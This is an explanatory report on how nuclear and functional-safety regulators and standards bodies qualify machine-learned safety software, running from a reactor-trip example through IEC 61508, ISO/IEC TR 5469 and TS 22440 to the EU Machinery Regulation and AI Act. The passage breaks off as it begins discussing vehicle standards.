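# How nuclear and functional-safety regulators qualify machine-learned software

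## What does it mean to qualify safety software, and why do learned components fit badly?

Safety software is software that people rely on to prevent accidents, for example by shutting down a reactor or stopping a press before it closes on someone's hand. In nuclear power, aviation and much of heavy industry, a developer has to qualify such software before anyone may use it. This means demonstrating, to the satisfaction of a regulator or an independent assessor, that the software is fit for a stated safety role. Qualification methods were developed for programs that engineers write line by line from a specification. Several steps of the usual demonstration don't work for a learned component, because it gets its behaviour from training on data and nobody writes down the rules it follows. General-purpose AI, such as large language models, is even harder to qualify because developers build it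 for many tasks and not for one specified function.

### A reactor trip, from hazard to approval

A pressurized-water reactor keeps its cooling water liquid, at around 300 °C, by holding it under high pressure. The *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training text of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives the normal pressure in one family of plants as 2,235 pounds per square inch (psi) above atmospheric, or about 154 bar. An ordinary control system maintains this pressure. Heaters raise it, a spray of cooler water lowers it, and relief valves open at 2,335 psi. A surge that these cannot control could break the coolant piping. So when at least two of four pressure transmitters read above 2,385 psi, the protection system trips the reactor by dropping the control rods into the core, which stops the chain reaction. Operators cannot block this trip. If it fails, spring-loaded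 safety valves are the next defence.

The trip is a safety function, meaning an action that brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a given hazard arises. This one is unusually easy to state because the safe state is "rods in" and the trigger is a single number.

The *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report*, which is an applicant's description of a reactor design and not a regulator's approval, gives the written requirement and design for a software version of the same trip. The designers chose the setpoint by starting from the safety limit in the accident analysis and leaving a margin for measurement error. They allow 4.8 seconds for the whole action. The rods need 3.65 seconds to come free and fall, and the breakers need 0.25 to open, which leaves 0.9 for sensing and computing. Four separate divisions each read one sensor, compare it with the setpoint and send the result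 to all the others. If two of the four vote to trip, the system cuts power to the magnets that hold up the rods, and the rods fall under gravity.

The EPR trip runs on TELEPERM XS, a digital platform for reactor protection. AREVA NP, then its supplier, had process engineers' requirements drawn up as function diagrams, generated the code automatically from the diagrams, and used simulation tests to check that nothing had changed along the way. The main step in the resulting code compares pressure with the setpoint and votes to trip if pressure is higher. An engineer can point to that comparison and to the sentence in the requirement that it came from.

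The software then goes through two kinds of check. Verification confirms that it meets its written requirements, and validation confirms that it does the job the plant needs. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British professional body for engineers, sums them up as "have we built it right?" and "have we built the right thing?" If a programmer types 2,835 where the requirement has 2,385, verification should catch it. If the requirement itself mistakenly has 2,835, the code will pass verification, and only validation can find the mistake.

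*Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, 2022) sets out what nuclear regulators and their technical advisers from nine countries agree these checks should include. The guidance is not binding. Tests should exercise every line of code and the boundary values of every input. The testers should be independent of the design team and write down the expected result before running each test. Each result should trace back to a requirement.

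All of this goes into a safety case, which *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. For the trip, the top claim might be that the reactor will shut down before the pressure reaches its limit. That claim would rest on others: that the setpoint is right, that the software implements it, and that both will stay true through years of maintenance. The regulator decides whether the argument holds for that plant.

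### Who writes the rules, who certifies and who licenses

Different bodies handle different parts of this process, and reports about "certified" software often fail to distinguish between them. Standards bodies such as the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write down good practice. IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety functions that depend on electronics and software. IEC 60880 covers software for the most important functions in a nuclear plant, and its European edition, *EN 60880:2009* (2009), covers the stages from requirements specification to operation. A standard is legally binding only when a law, licence or contract requires it.

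Certifiers are usually private companies that assess a product against a standard. Framatome's *TELEPERM XS* (2025), a manufacturer's brochure, cites assessment and certification of the platform by independent test institutions. Regulators such as the NRC and the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) decide whether a particular plant may run with a particular system. In aviation, "certification" is the regulator's own act, and the European regulator, EASA, approves the aircraft design. The division between certifiers and regulators is not perfectly clear in nuclear power either. ISTec, one of the German members of the regulators' task force, is part of TÜV Rheinland, a group that also certifies products.

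The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software does not accept a certificate as a safety demonstration, because a certificate is not specific to the plant or the application. It also warns that a certificate is much less useful if the installed version differs from the one the certifier examined. Both warnings matter more for learned components, because their performance depends on how closely the place of use resembles the place where their data came from.

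### Why standards grade software by rigour

Equipment fails in two ways. Random failures include a transmitter wearing out or a circuit board burning through. Nobody can predict when one will happen, but maintenance records give the rate, and the two-out-of-four vote handles them well because if one division fails, any two of the other three can still trip the reactor. A systematic failure comes from a fault in specification, design or training, and it recurs whenever the triggering conditions recur. If all four divisions run the same program and that program has the comparison the wrong way round, none of them will trip the reactor when it should. This is a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly redundant components fail from one shared cause, and voting does not protect against it. The EPR design therefore adds a second automatic trip system built on different technology, as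 well as manual trip buttons.

IEC 61508 uses four safety integrity levels (SILs) to grade how dependable a safety function must be. For a function that rarely has to act, such as a trip, each level corresponds to a range for the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the function fails when needed.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | In words |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 down to 0.01 | fails between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 demands |
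| SIL 2 | 0.01 down to 0.001 | between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 down to 0.0001 | between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 down to 0.00001 | between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 |

Nuclear standards mostly sort functions into categories A, B and C, with the reactor trip in category A. But nuclear safety analyses also set targets for the probability of failure on demand (pfd).

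Engineers can calculate a pfd for hardware from failure rates and inspection intervals. Software does not wear out. It fails when inputs in service trigger a hidden fault, and showing by statistical testing that this is very unlikely takes a great many realistic trials. The standards therefore grade software mainly by how rigorously its developers worked. A higher SIL requires stricter methods of specification, design, analysis and test, and the IET describes matching methods to risk as a matter of engineering judgement. Rigour is thus a proxy for reliability. Nobody has shown by measurement that a given set of methods yields a pfd of 0.0001, and the regulators' task force concedes that compliance with a standard often does not by itself show convincingly that a system is safe enough.

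The proxy is reasonable on the premise that a disciplined process carries the designers' intent into the code, where reviewers can see it, and that analysis and testing can find the faults that slip in. This premise appears in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), research that ONR commissioned from Adelard, a British safety consultancy.

### How a component learns

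A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It multiplies its inputs by some of them, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums, and usually repeats this several times. Before training, the parameters are arbitrary and so is the output. In the most common kind of training, supervised learning, an algorithm compares the network's output on an example with the answer the developers want, then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this with further examples, often millions of times.

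Developers keep some examples back as test data, because a network can score well on its training data by picking up accidents in it. Adelard describes a hypothetical X-ray classifier that detects the name of the hospital printed on the image, since most of the positive cases came from there, and misses the disease. A test set cut from the same collection would share that quirk and would not expose it. For the same reason a good test score can mislead when there is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in service and those in training or testing. Developers try to contain the problem by stating an operational design domain, the set of conditions within which the system is meant to work. (Machine-learning engineers also speak of "validation data", which they use to monitor training. This has little to do with validation in the safety engineer's sense.)

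Some systems keep learning in service. A safety argument for such a system would have to show that every change it might make to itself is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. The IET likewise finds learning in operation inconsistent with conventional functional-safety standards, which require any changed system to be checked again before it returns to service. The realistic candidate for qualification is therefore a frozen model, a learned component whose parameters do not change after approval.

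### Putting a network in place of the comparison

An engineer would have no reason to train a network to compare one number with another, but might train one to trip earlier. A small frozen model could take the last ten readings each of pressure, water level and temperature, 30 numbers in all, and feed them to 16 units. Each unit outputs zero until its weighted sum passes a threshold, and the model combines the 16 results into "trip" or "don't trip". With 513 parameters, this network is tiny by current standards, but the chain from hazard to approval already breaks in several places.

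The first problem with a learned component is that the written requirement doesn't determine what it does. Engineers can still write "trip when a dangerous surge is developing", but the network learns its behaviour from examples, so the dataset becomes the working specification, as Adelard points out. Any mislabelled or missing case is then an error in the specification, and the important cases are scarce because real plants seldom come close to bursting a pipe. Most examples of surges would have to come from a simulator. If simulated signals are smoother than real ones, the network may learn to treat smoothness as a sign of danger, and engineers could not detect this from the written requirement.

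The trace from requirement to code is also lost. None of the network's 513 parameters stands for 2,385 psi, so a reviewer cannot find the trip condition by reading them. Conventional methods still work on the program that runs the network. Static analysis, for example, can show that the program will not crash, but these methods cannot verify what the network has learned to do. Repairs are harder too. An engineer who finds a fault in the coded trip can correct a line and work out what else the change affects, whereas retraining can change every parameter and alter outputs that used to be right. Adelard notes that even reordering the training data can significantly change the result, so any retraining is likely to mean validating the whole model again.

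Tests can meet a code coverage requirement while checking little of a neural network's behavior. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software holds that its positions continue to apply to machine learning, so tests would still have to exercise every line of code. Almost any single test of this network does, because the program is little more than a loop that multiplies and adds. But each of the 16 units can be on or off for a given input. That allows up to 2^16, or 65,536, combinations, each with its own formula for the output, compared with two cases in the coded trip.

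Testers also cannot easily infer from one test how the software will handle similar inputs. The task force warns that they cannot simply interpolate between tests even with ordinary software. Instead, they study the design to see which inputs the program treats alike, then test the boundaries of each group. The coded trip has one boundary, at the setpoint. A trained network's boundaries cannot be read from its design, and a slight change of input can cross one that nobody knew about. Adelard reports defects far from any expected boundary, and the IET gives the example of a road sign that a vision system may misread after someone puts stickers on it.

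This is less of a problem for a network of 513 parameters than those two sources might suggest, since much of their concern is with images and video. The network is a simple linear formula within each of the 65,536 combinations, so a computer could check them one by one and prove, say, that the model always trips when every pressure reading is above 2,385 psi. However, the number of combinations doubles with each added unit, so this method soon becomes impractical. The deeper limit is that a proof needs a property that someone can write down. The property in this example is the old requirement, which a single comparison already met. A designer could keep that comparison beside the network as a runtime monitor, a separate component that forces a trip whatever the network's output. But the network was meant to provide early warning, for which nobody had an exact rule. Adelard makes the general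 point that if engineers could state the right output for every input, they could probably build the function without AI.

Redundancy does not solve the problem either. Four divisions running the same frozen model share all its faults. Training four different networks, on reordered data or on different subsets, might help, but Adelard calls the effect of such variations unpredictable, and a mistake in the shared data would still affect all four.

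The failures of a frozen model are systematic in principle, since the same input always gives the same output. Adelard concludes that it makes more sense in practice to treat them as random, because engineers can rarely describe the inputs that cause them. But treating failures as random requires measuring their rate, and the standards came to rely on rigour because that rate is difficult to measure for software.

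## What does IEC 61508 allow?

IEC 61508 does not ban AI in serious safety functions, though engineers often cite it as if it did. The only line about artificial intelligence in the tables of the current edition, from 2010, concerns a narrow technique for correcting faults. The obstacle for a neural network is that the rest of the standard is based on the assumption that engineers wrote the software from a specification. A third edition, whose final vote closed on 13 November 2026, would open a route for some learned components. That route depends on a separate document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, at least part of which was still a draft in spring 2026.

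### One row in a table

Part 3 of the standard covers software. Its second edition (IEC, 2010) replaced one from 1998. Its annexes contain tables of techniques, roughly one table for each stage of development. The tables grade each technique for SIL 1 to SIL 4, the standard's scale of dependability. "HR" means highly recommended, "R" means recommended, a dash means no recommendation either way, and "NR" means positively not recommended. NR techniques are not prohibited, but a developer who uses one, or leaves out an HR technique, has to record the reasons during safety planning and agree them with the assessor.

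The row on AI is in Table A.2, which covers software architecture. It predates modern machine learning and was already in IEC (1997), a draft of the first edition. Here it is with some neighbouring rows, as they appear in that draft.

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault detection and diagnosis | – | R | HR | HR |
| Recovery block | R | R | R | R |
| Graceful degradation | R | R | HR | HR |
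| Artificial intelligence – fault correction | – | NR | NR | NR |
| Dynamic reconfiguration | – | NR | NR | NR |

The AI row kept its grades in the 2010 edition. *AI at work* (2021) reports that the row gives no recommendation at SIL 1, and *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) reports that it lists AI as not recommended (NR) from SIL 2 to SIL 4.

All five techniques are ways for a system to cope with its own failures. If one of a reactor's pressure transmitters starts to drift, for example, a fault-correcting program might estimate the correct pressure from other readings and substitute that figure while the plant is running. With dynamic reconfiguration, the system rearranges its own software after a failure. In both cases, the safety system changes its behaviour in service when something has already gone wrong, with results its designers may not have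 foreseen.

Part 7 of the standard describes the techniques, and its entry on AI is surprisingly positive. According to the entry, AI-based systems can forecast and correct faults "in a very efficient way", using rules derived directly from the specification. That sounds more like the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s than a network trained on examples. Braband, of the train maker Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the certifier TÜV Rheinland, conclude that IEC was worried about using AI to respond to faults in the control system. They argue that the row does not apply if AI performs the control function itself.

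Others read it much more broadly. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a chipmaker's blog post, describes the "key guidance" as a recommendation against AI above SIL 1. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) makes the same claim and extends it to standards derived from IEC 61508, such as those for machinery and the process industry.

The wording of the row, its neighbours and the description in Part 7 all favour the narrow reading. Still, the broad reading reflects valid concerns. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* lists the properties that IEC thought AI might compromise, among them correctness against the specification, understandability, predictability and testability. Those concerns remain even without the supposed ban, and they apply to a trained network at least as much as to an expert system.

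### What an assessor would ask for

Even if no row forbids a trained network, its developers still have to satisfy the rest of Part 3. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry body, publishes a template that assessors can use to check whether they have. At every SIL, the assessor looks for software requirements that are precise, unambiguous and traceable to the requirements of the whole system. The validation plan should list the input signals, with their sequences and values, and the expected outputs. At SIL 3, developers should show quantitatively that the requirements are complete, for example by analysing every state the system can be in. At SIL 4, they should also specify the safety function in a formal, mathematical language.

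A team might build a network that watches a press through a camera and stops it when a hand comes too close. As with the reactor network, the team could not trace the requirement into the parameters and would have no complete set of states to analyse. The template also has a minimum list of items to keep under version control, which includes source code, test results and development tools but not training data.

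*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion through different reasoning. Like Braband and Schäbe, it links the AI row to fault correction, but it concludes that learned systems cannot meet the functional safety standards directly, because they generalize from a finite dataset and inherently have some probability of error.

Braband and Schäbe propose accepting that probability and giving the network part of the allowance that a safety function already has for random hardware failures. For example, if a SIL 2 function may fail on at most 1 demand in 100, designers could allot half of that to the network, which could then miss up to 1 hand in 200. This proposal departs from the 2010 edition's reliance on rigorous development, and it would require measuring the network's error rate in conditions that match the workplace.

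### Technology classes and usage levels

In January 2024, ISO and IEC addressed this gap in *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually known as TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) has adopted the text unchanged under the same title. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers information and contains no requirements. However, Ladkin cautions in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024) that courts may still treat such a document as evidence of good practice.

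TR 5469 sorts uses of AI along two scales. The technology class depends on whether anybody knows how to show that the component is safe:

- Class I: developers can build and review the component with existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards cover only part of the problem, but developers can identify further methods that cover the rest.
- Class III: existing standards are not enough, and no known methods make up the difference.

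One component can contain elements of different classes. The code library that does a network's arithmetic may be class I while the trained model is class II or III. A class is a judgement about the methods available at the time, so a component can move from class III to class II without anyone changing it.

The usage level describes how directly the AI affects a safety function. The examples in this table are illustrative and all concern a factory press.

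| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system; can make decisions automatically | A camera network stops the press |
| A2 | Part of the safety system; cannot make decisions automatically | A model diagnoses brake wear for the safety system |
| B1 | Used only in development; the resulting function can decide automatically | A tool helps write the stopping logic |
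| B2 | Used only in development; the resulting function cannot decide automatically | A tool helps write a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A model slows the press early, so that the light curtain has to stop it less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated well enough to have no effect on it | A model counts finished parts on an isolated computer |

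The two scales combine as follows.

| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels A1 to C | Existing standards apply | Existing concepts, plus additional requirements suited to the case | No adequate methods known in January 2024 |
| Level D | Existing standards apply | Existing standards apply | Existing standards apply |

At levels A1 to C, all learning must happen offline, during development. Only systems at level D may continue learning in service.

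For class II, TR 5469 gives developers a procedure for working out the "additional requirements suited to the case", rather than a list of them. The procedure divides the making of an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, learning from it, and producing outputs. At each stage, developers choose the properties they need, find methods relevant to those properties, and set criteria for accepting the results. They then combine everything into an overall argument that the risk is acceptable, such as a safety case. The later chapters survey methods that might help, such as tests on separate data and supervision functions that keep the system within safe limits.

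Neither scale includes safety integrity levels, so a class II network that decides automatically is in the same box of the table whether its failure would cause a minor injury or kill several people. The additional requirements should presumably be stricter in the second case, but the table does not show by how much.

Ladkin raises a different objection, that the report describes AI too narrowly. In NASA's flight experiments with a modified F-15, a neural network adjusted the commands to the aircraft's control surfaces and kept learning in flight. Ladkin argues that this does not fit a description in which an algorithm queries a model and returns a prediction. The published text may be a later version than the one Ladkin quotes, because it refers to a model and its parameters instead of an algorithm and a model. Either way, a network that learns in flight fails the rule on offline learning.

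### Three examples

The first example is a linear regression used to protect an electric motor. Engineers want to estimate the temperature of the windings without putting a sensor inside, so they fit a formula to measurements: temperature = air temperature + *k* × current². Suppose the fit gives *k* = 0.012. At 80 amperes, the estimate is then about 77 °C above the air temperature, or 102 °C on a 25 °C day. The protection system stops the motor if the estimate reaches 130 °C.

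This is level A1, since the estimate leads to an automatic stop, but it can be class I. TR 5469 allows for learned parameters that engineers can analyse and verify afterwards, and *k* is a good candidate. Heating is proportional to the square of the current, so a reviewer can compare the fitted value with what the motor's resistance and cooling would suggest. The data still needs checking. Braband and Schäbe use the statistician Francis Anscombe's classic example of four datasets whose summary statistics agree to at least two decimal places. A straight line suits only one. Another follows a curve, a third contains an outlier, and in the fourth a single extreme point determines the slope, but a plot is enough to reveal these differences. A regression with hundreds of inputs and no physical theory behind them would be much harder to place in class I.

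The second example, the frozen vision network that stops the press, is also level A1. The program that runs it can be class I. Whether the trained model is class II or class III depends on what the developers can show. A fixed camera over one model of press, with controlled lighting and a list of permitted gloves, limits the problem. The developers can collect images for each condition, test on separate data and check for changes once the network is in service, such as new lighting or a replaced sensor, which TR 5469 gives as causes of data drift. If those methods together establish the properties that the safety function needs, the network is class II. A network meant to recognize any person in any workshop may well be class III.

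The designers could also change the usage level. If a conventional light curtain performs the required stop and the network only slows the press beforehand, the network is at level C. It still has to meet additional requirements, but the safety argument depends on it less.

For the third example, suppose a chemical plant gives a language model access to its alarms and operators' messages and lets it decide when to shut down a pump. This is also level A1. The developers would have to state what the model must do for any text it might receive, then find methods to show that it will do so. There is no accepted set of such methods, so the model is class III under the report's definitions. If a frozen model instead only sorted alarm messages into five fixed categories, it would resemble other classifiers, and its developers could try to argue for class II.

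Limiting a class III model to an advisory role is not enough to bring it within the existing standards. A language model that suggests which alarms operators should look at first may affect how often the safety system has to act. That puts it at level C, where TR 5469 identifies no adequate methods for class III. The model reaches level D, which the existing standards cover, only if it is truly separate from safety decisions, for example when it summarizes old maintenance reports that nobody uses to make them.

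### The third edition

IEC sent drafts of the third edition to its national members for a vote in February 2025. The draft of Part 4, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), adds definitions of "software technology classes". TR 5469 presents its classes only as an example of how to sort AI, but the third-edition drafts use them to define what the standard covers.

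The draft of Part 1, which sets the general requirements, is on the consultation page of BSI, the British standards body, under the title *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*. Its scope includes class I software without conditions and class II software "in combination with the additional requirements provided in ISO/IEC TS 22440". Class III appears only in a note, which allows a safety integrity level (SIL) for the hardware that runs software of any class. A manufacturer could therefore claim a SIL for the computer that runs a language model, but the claim would not cover the model's decisions.

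The draft of Part 3, on software, does not match Part 1. The scope clause in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3* says that Part 3 applies to class I, followed by a semicolon and the words "software technology class II and III", with no verb. Read literally, this brings all three classes into scope without any condition about TS 22440, which is mentioned only in a note. The wording is more likely a drafting error. The committee may have lost a phrase such as "does not apply to", which would reverse the meaning, or failed to update the clause when it changed Part 1. The two parts also cite different clauses of Part 4 for the definitions. Part 1 cites 3.2.15 to 3.2.17 and Part 3 cites 3.2.14 to 3.2.16, but clause 3.2.17 in the draft of Part 4 is about checking the output of software tools.

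Part 1 is the better guide to what the committee intended, because its general requirements apply to all the other parts and its wording is complete. On that reading, class III can't be qualified under the standard, although the draft doesn't expressly prohibit it.

IEC has not yet published the final text. It registered the final draft of Part 3 for formal approval on 1 June 2026. Its records for Part 1 (IEC, 2026) and Part 3 (IEC, 2026) list both as still in development and give 13 November as the close of voting, but do not give the result. The summary of changes for Part 1 includes a clarification of scope on "artificial intelligence" and software technology classes, so the idea was kept from the 2025 draft, but the summary does not include the exact wording on class III.

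The summary for Part 3 does not mention AI. It mentions guidance on "data driven systems", which now has its own annex. The term seems to refer to conventional software that engineers configure with application data, not machine learning, judging by the title of the corresponding annex in IEC's 2025 draft of Part 3. The 2010 edition already had guidance on such systems.

The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then the 2010 edition remains the published standard.

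### The specification that class II depends on

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is a technical specification. Unlike a technical report, it can contain requirements, but standards bodies use the format for subjects not yet settled enough for a full international standard. According to BSI, a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing it in three parts.

| Part | Content | Latest stage on record |
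|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements | Registered as a project, May 2024 |
| 2 | Guidance | Registered as a project, May 2024 |
| 3 | Examples of application | Committee draft; comment period closed April 2026 |

The entries for Part 1 (ISO/IEC) and Part 2 (ISO/IEC) are old, and both parts have probably advanced since. In February 2025, Germany's standards body, DIN, opened its own project for Part 1, *Artificial intelligence*. The entry for Part 3 (ISO/IEC) is recent. A committee draft normally still needs revision and another vote before publication.

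Conformity will depend on Part 1 of the specification, which will contain the requirements. If the third edition of IEC 61508 is published first and keeps the wording of the 2025 draft, it will cover class II components before the additional requirements they must meet are final. A developer could follow a draft of TS 22440 and try to persuade an assessor that this is good enough, but could not properly claim that a class II component conforms to the standard.

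IEC 61508 would still depend on TS 22440 after both are published, because the draft of IEC 61508 refers to TS 22440 without a date. Under the usual ISO and IEC rule, an undated reference means the latest edition, so a revision of TS 22440 could change what class II components have to satisfy without a new vote on IEC 61508. A company with a product already on the market would want to know which edition its assessor had used.

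### Is the deferral sensible?

There are good reasons to keep the requirements for AI in a separate document. IEC has taken more than sixteen years to replace the 2010 edition, and a list of machine learning techniques from 2010 would be almost useless today. Committees can revise a technical specification sooner. The usual kind of table is also unlikely to work. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), from a German project on auditing AI, argues that fixed rules for choosing measures by SIL can hardly carry over to machine learning. It proposes that developers instead argue in each case that the measures they chose are sufficient.

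The European standard for railway software, EN 50716, does name "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" in a table row, but this has not settled how to assess machine learning. In April 2026 the standard's committee circulated a draft amendment (reproduced in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*) to clear up misunderstandings about that row. The amendment states, for example, that the table does not apply directly to support tools. The committee chose not to relax the provisions themselves, reasoning that mature standards for verifying AI in such uses do not yet exist.

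The main argument against the deferral is that machine-learned software is already in use where failures can kill. Ladkin gives the example of automated vision in road vehicles. Without common requirements, each assessor has to decide what is enough for a class II component, and two assessors may reasonably disagree. The boundary with class III is an even bigger problem. A component is class II if suitable methods exist, so somebody has to judge whether they do, and the developer has an interest in the answer. Committees that base standards for particular industries on IEC 61508 will inherit the uncertainty too.

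The separation seems right but poorly timed. There is no agreed list of techniques that IEC could have put in Part 3, and waiting for one would have delayed the many other changes in the third edition. But the scope clause admits class II on conditions that are still being written, so it gives developers little guidance. TS 22440 would help most if it included a test for telling class II from class III that does not rely on the developer's own judgement, and requirements that become stricter as the SIL rises.

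## Which learned safety functions have been certified in machinery and vehicles?

From 20 January 2027, anyone who sells machinery with a learned safety function in the European Union may first need to have an independent body assess that function. Certificates under the new rules cannot be used before that date, and specialists disagree about whether the rules cover frozen models. Carmakers have a voluntary specification for AI safety, ISO/PAS 8800. Two prominent approvals in the industry cover a chip and a whole driving system, but neither assigns a safety level to a learned function on its own.

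### Who has to assess the component

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, is binding law in every member state. It replaces a 2006 directive and covers products such as presses and cranes. It does not cover cars, which fall under separate legislation, or machinery specially designed for nuclear installations if compliance could undermine nuclear safety.

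Manufacturers assess most machinery themselves, but Annex I of the Regulation lists exceptions in two parts. Part B includes hand-loaded metal presses and devices that detect people. Their manufacturers may still do the assessment alone if they follow harmonised standards (European standards recognised under EU law) that cover every relevant requirement. The assessment of Part A products must always involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

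Four of the six entries in Part A are mechanical, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two concern safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". One covers safety components sold separately, including software, and the other covers systems built into a machine.

The criteria for Part A help explain why it includes learned components. A category belongs in Part A if it carries a serious inherent risk and meets at least one of four conditions. Two of these, a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty in existing risk assessment methods, fit machine learning well. The other two depend on a record of repeated accidents or misapplied standards, which a new technology is unlikely to have. The Commission can move categories between the parts, so learned components could move to Part B once good standards exist.

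The notified body can examine a representative design, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system or check each unit. If a machine has a built-in learned system, the notified body assesses only that system, according to guidance in the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026). For example, if a learned vision system stops a press, the notified body assesses the vision system, not the whole press. The manufacturer still has to assess how the two interact, because a hand that is detected quickly can still be injured if the press takes too long to stop.

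The Regulation also requires control systems with self-evolving behaviour to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The system must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must be able to show authorities this data for a year. These technical requirements set no error rate or safety integrity level and do not mention training data.

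### Does "self-evolving" include frozen models?

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The certifier Intertek (2025) reads it broadly enough to include a frozen model, because the model's behaviour emerged from training, which also makes it hard to predict. Intertek sells assessments of this kind, so it has an interest in the answer. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) appears to disagree, as its slides from May 2026 list fully trained systems among those outside the Regulation's idea of AI.

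The wording favours the narrower reading. A frozen model does not evolve, and if every learned component counted as self-evolving, the term "self-evolving" would add nothing to "machine learning approaches". The Regulation also requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its life, which suggests change after sale. Its recitals, which explain the law's purpose, describe machines that can learn to perform new actions. Lawmakers also had a clearer distinction available in a technical report on machine learning in machinery (ISO, 2021), which separates training from inference, when the trained system operates.

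The purpose of the rule suggests that the two entries in Part A also cover frozen models, which stop learning before they enter service. The concerns about missing standards and uncertain risk assessment apply to these models too. If the entries covered only components that keep learning in service, they would apply to almost nothing, because safety engineers rarely accept such components and the Regulation forbids a machine to change its own settings or rules where this could create a hazard. The frozen models that manufacturers want to sell would not be covered.

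How much this matters depends on the product. The table compares four examples.

| Component | If frozen models count as self-evolving | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional light curtain on a press | Manufacturer can assess it alone if harmonised standards cover everything relevant | Same |
| Frozen camera network that detects people near a press | Notified body required | Notified body required unless harmonised standards cover everything relevant |
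| Frozen network that stops a crane before it is overloaded | Notified body required | Manufacturer can assess it alone |
| Camera network that keeps learning in service | Notified body required | Notified body required |

The camera network is likely to need a notified body on either reading, because devices that detect people are in Part B and existing standards were not written for learned detection. The crane is where the disagreement has most effect. Load monitors for lifting machinery are not in Annex I, so the narrow reading would let the manufacturer approve its own network. (This assumes that the network does not also count as a "logic unit", which is another entry in Part B.)

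Industry associations complained about the uncertainty in their *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025). They pointed out that the interpretation affects how engineers design a machine's control system from the start, and asked for a delay of at least 24 months after the Commission's official guide settles it. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed any postponement.

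The industry request has not succeeded so far. The EU amended the Machinery Regulation in July 2026 but changed neither the start date nor the two entries. The guide is also late. On 11 November 2026, IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a news page from a compliance software company, reported that the Commission had released four chapters, on subjects such as cybersecurity and vibration. The editorial group had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions. The finished guide will not be binding, and a court could read the law differently. A manufacturer with a frozen model would be wise to approach a notified body now, especially if it might otherwise have to withdraw the product later.

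### How the AI Act now fits in

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include some safety components of products. The original 2024 version would have applied these requirements directly to machinery, alongside the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this when it came into force on 27 July 2026.

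Under the new arrangement, most of the AI Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on data governance, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk organisation, says manufacturers should in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

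This is simpler for manufacturers, but notified bodies may have to assess learned components for up to 18 months after January 2027 before the detailed AI requirements apply. Some of their guidance also needs revision. In one sheet, the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery bases their role on a provision of the AI Act that no longer applies to machinery. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for AI, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act to show that they meet the corresponding machinery requirements.

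The July amendment also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to the recitals, a system meant only for convenience or better performance does not fulfil a safety function, but it could still qualify under the second criterion. For example, a network that adjusts a press's speed only to save energy would be a safety component if its failure could injure the operator. The Machinery Regulation's definition is narrower, covering only components designed or intended for a safety function and sold separately.

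Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a safety component in a product was high-risk only if product law required a third party to assess the product. If the narrow reading of "self-evolving" prevails, some frozen models could therefore avoid both assessment by a notified body and the AI requirements due in 2028.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for vehicles

Vehicle engineers already had two main safety standards. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software, and grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but a sensor or algorithm is not good enough for the situation. A network's failure to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual coat usually falls under ISO 21448.

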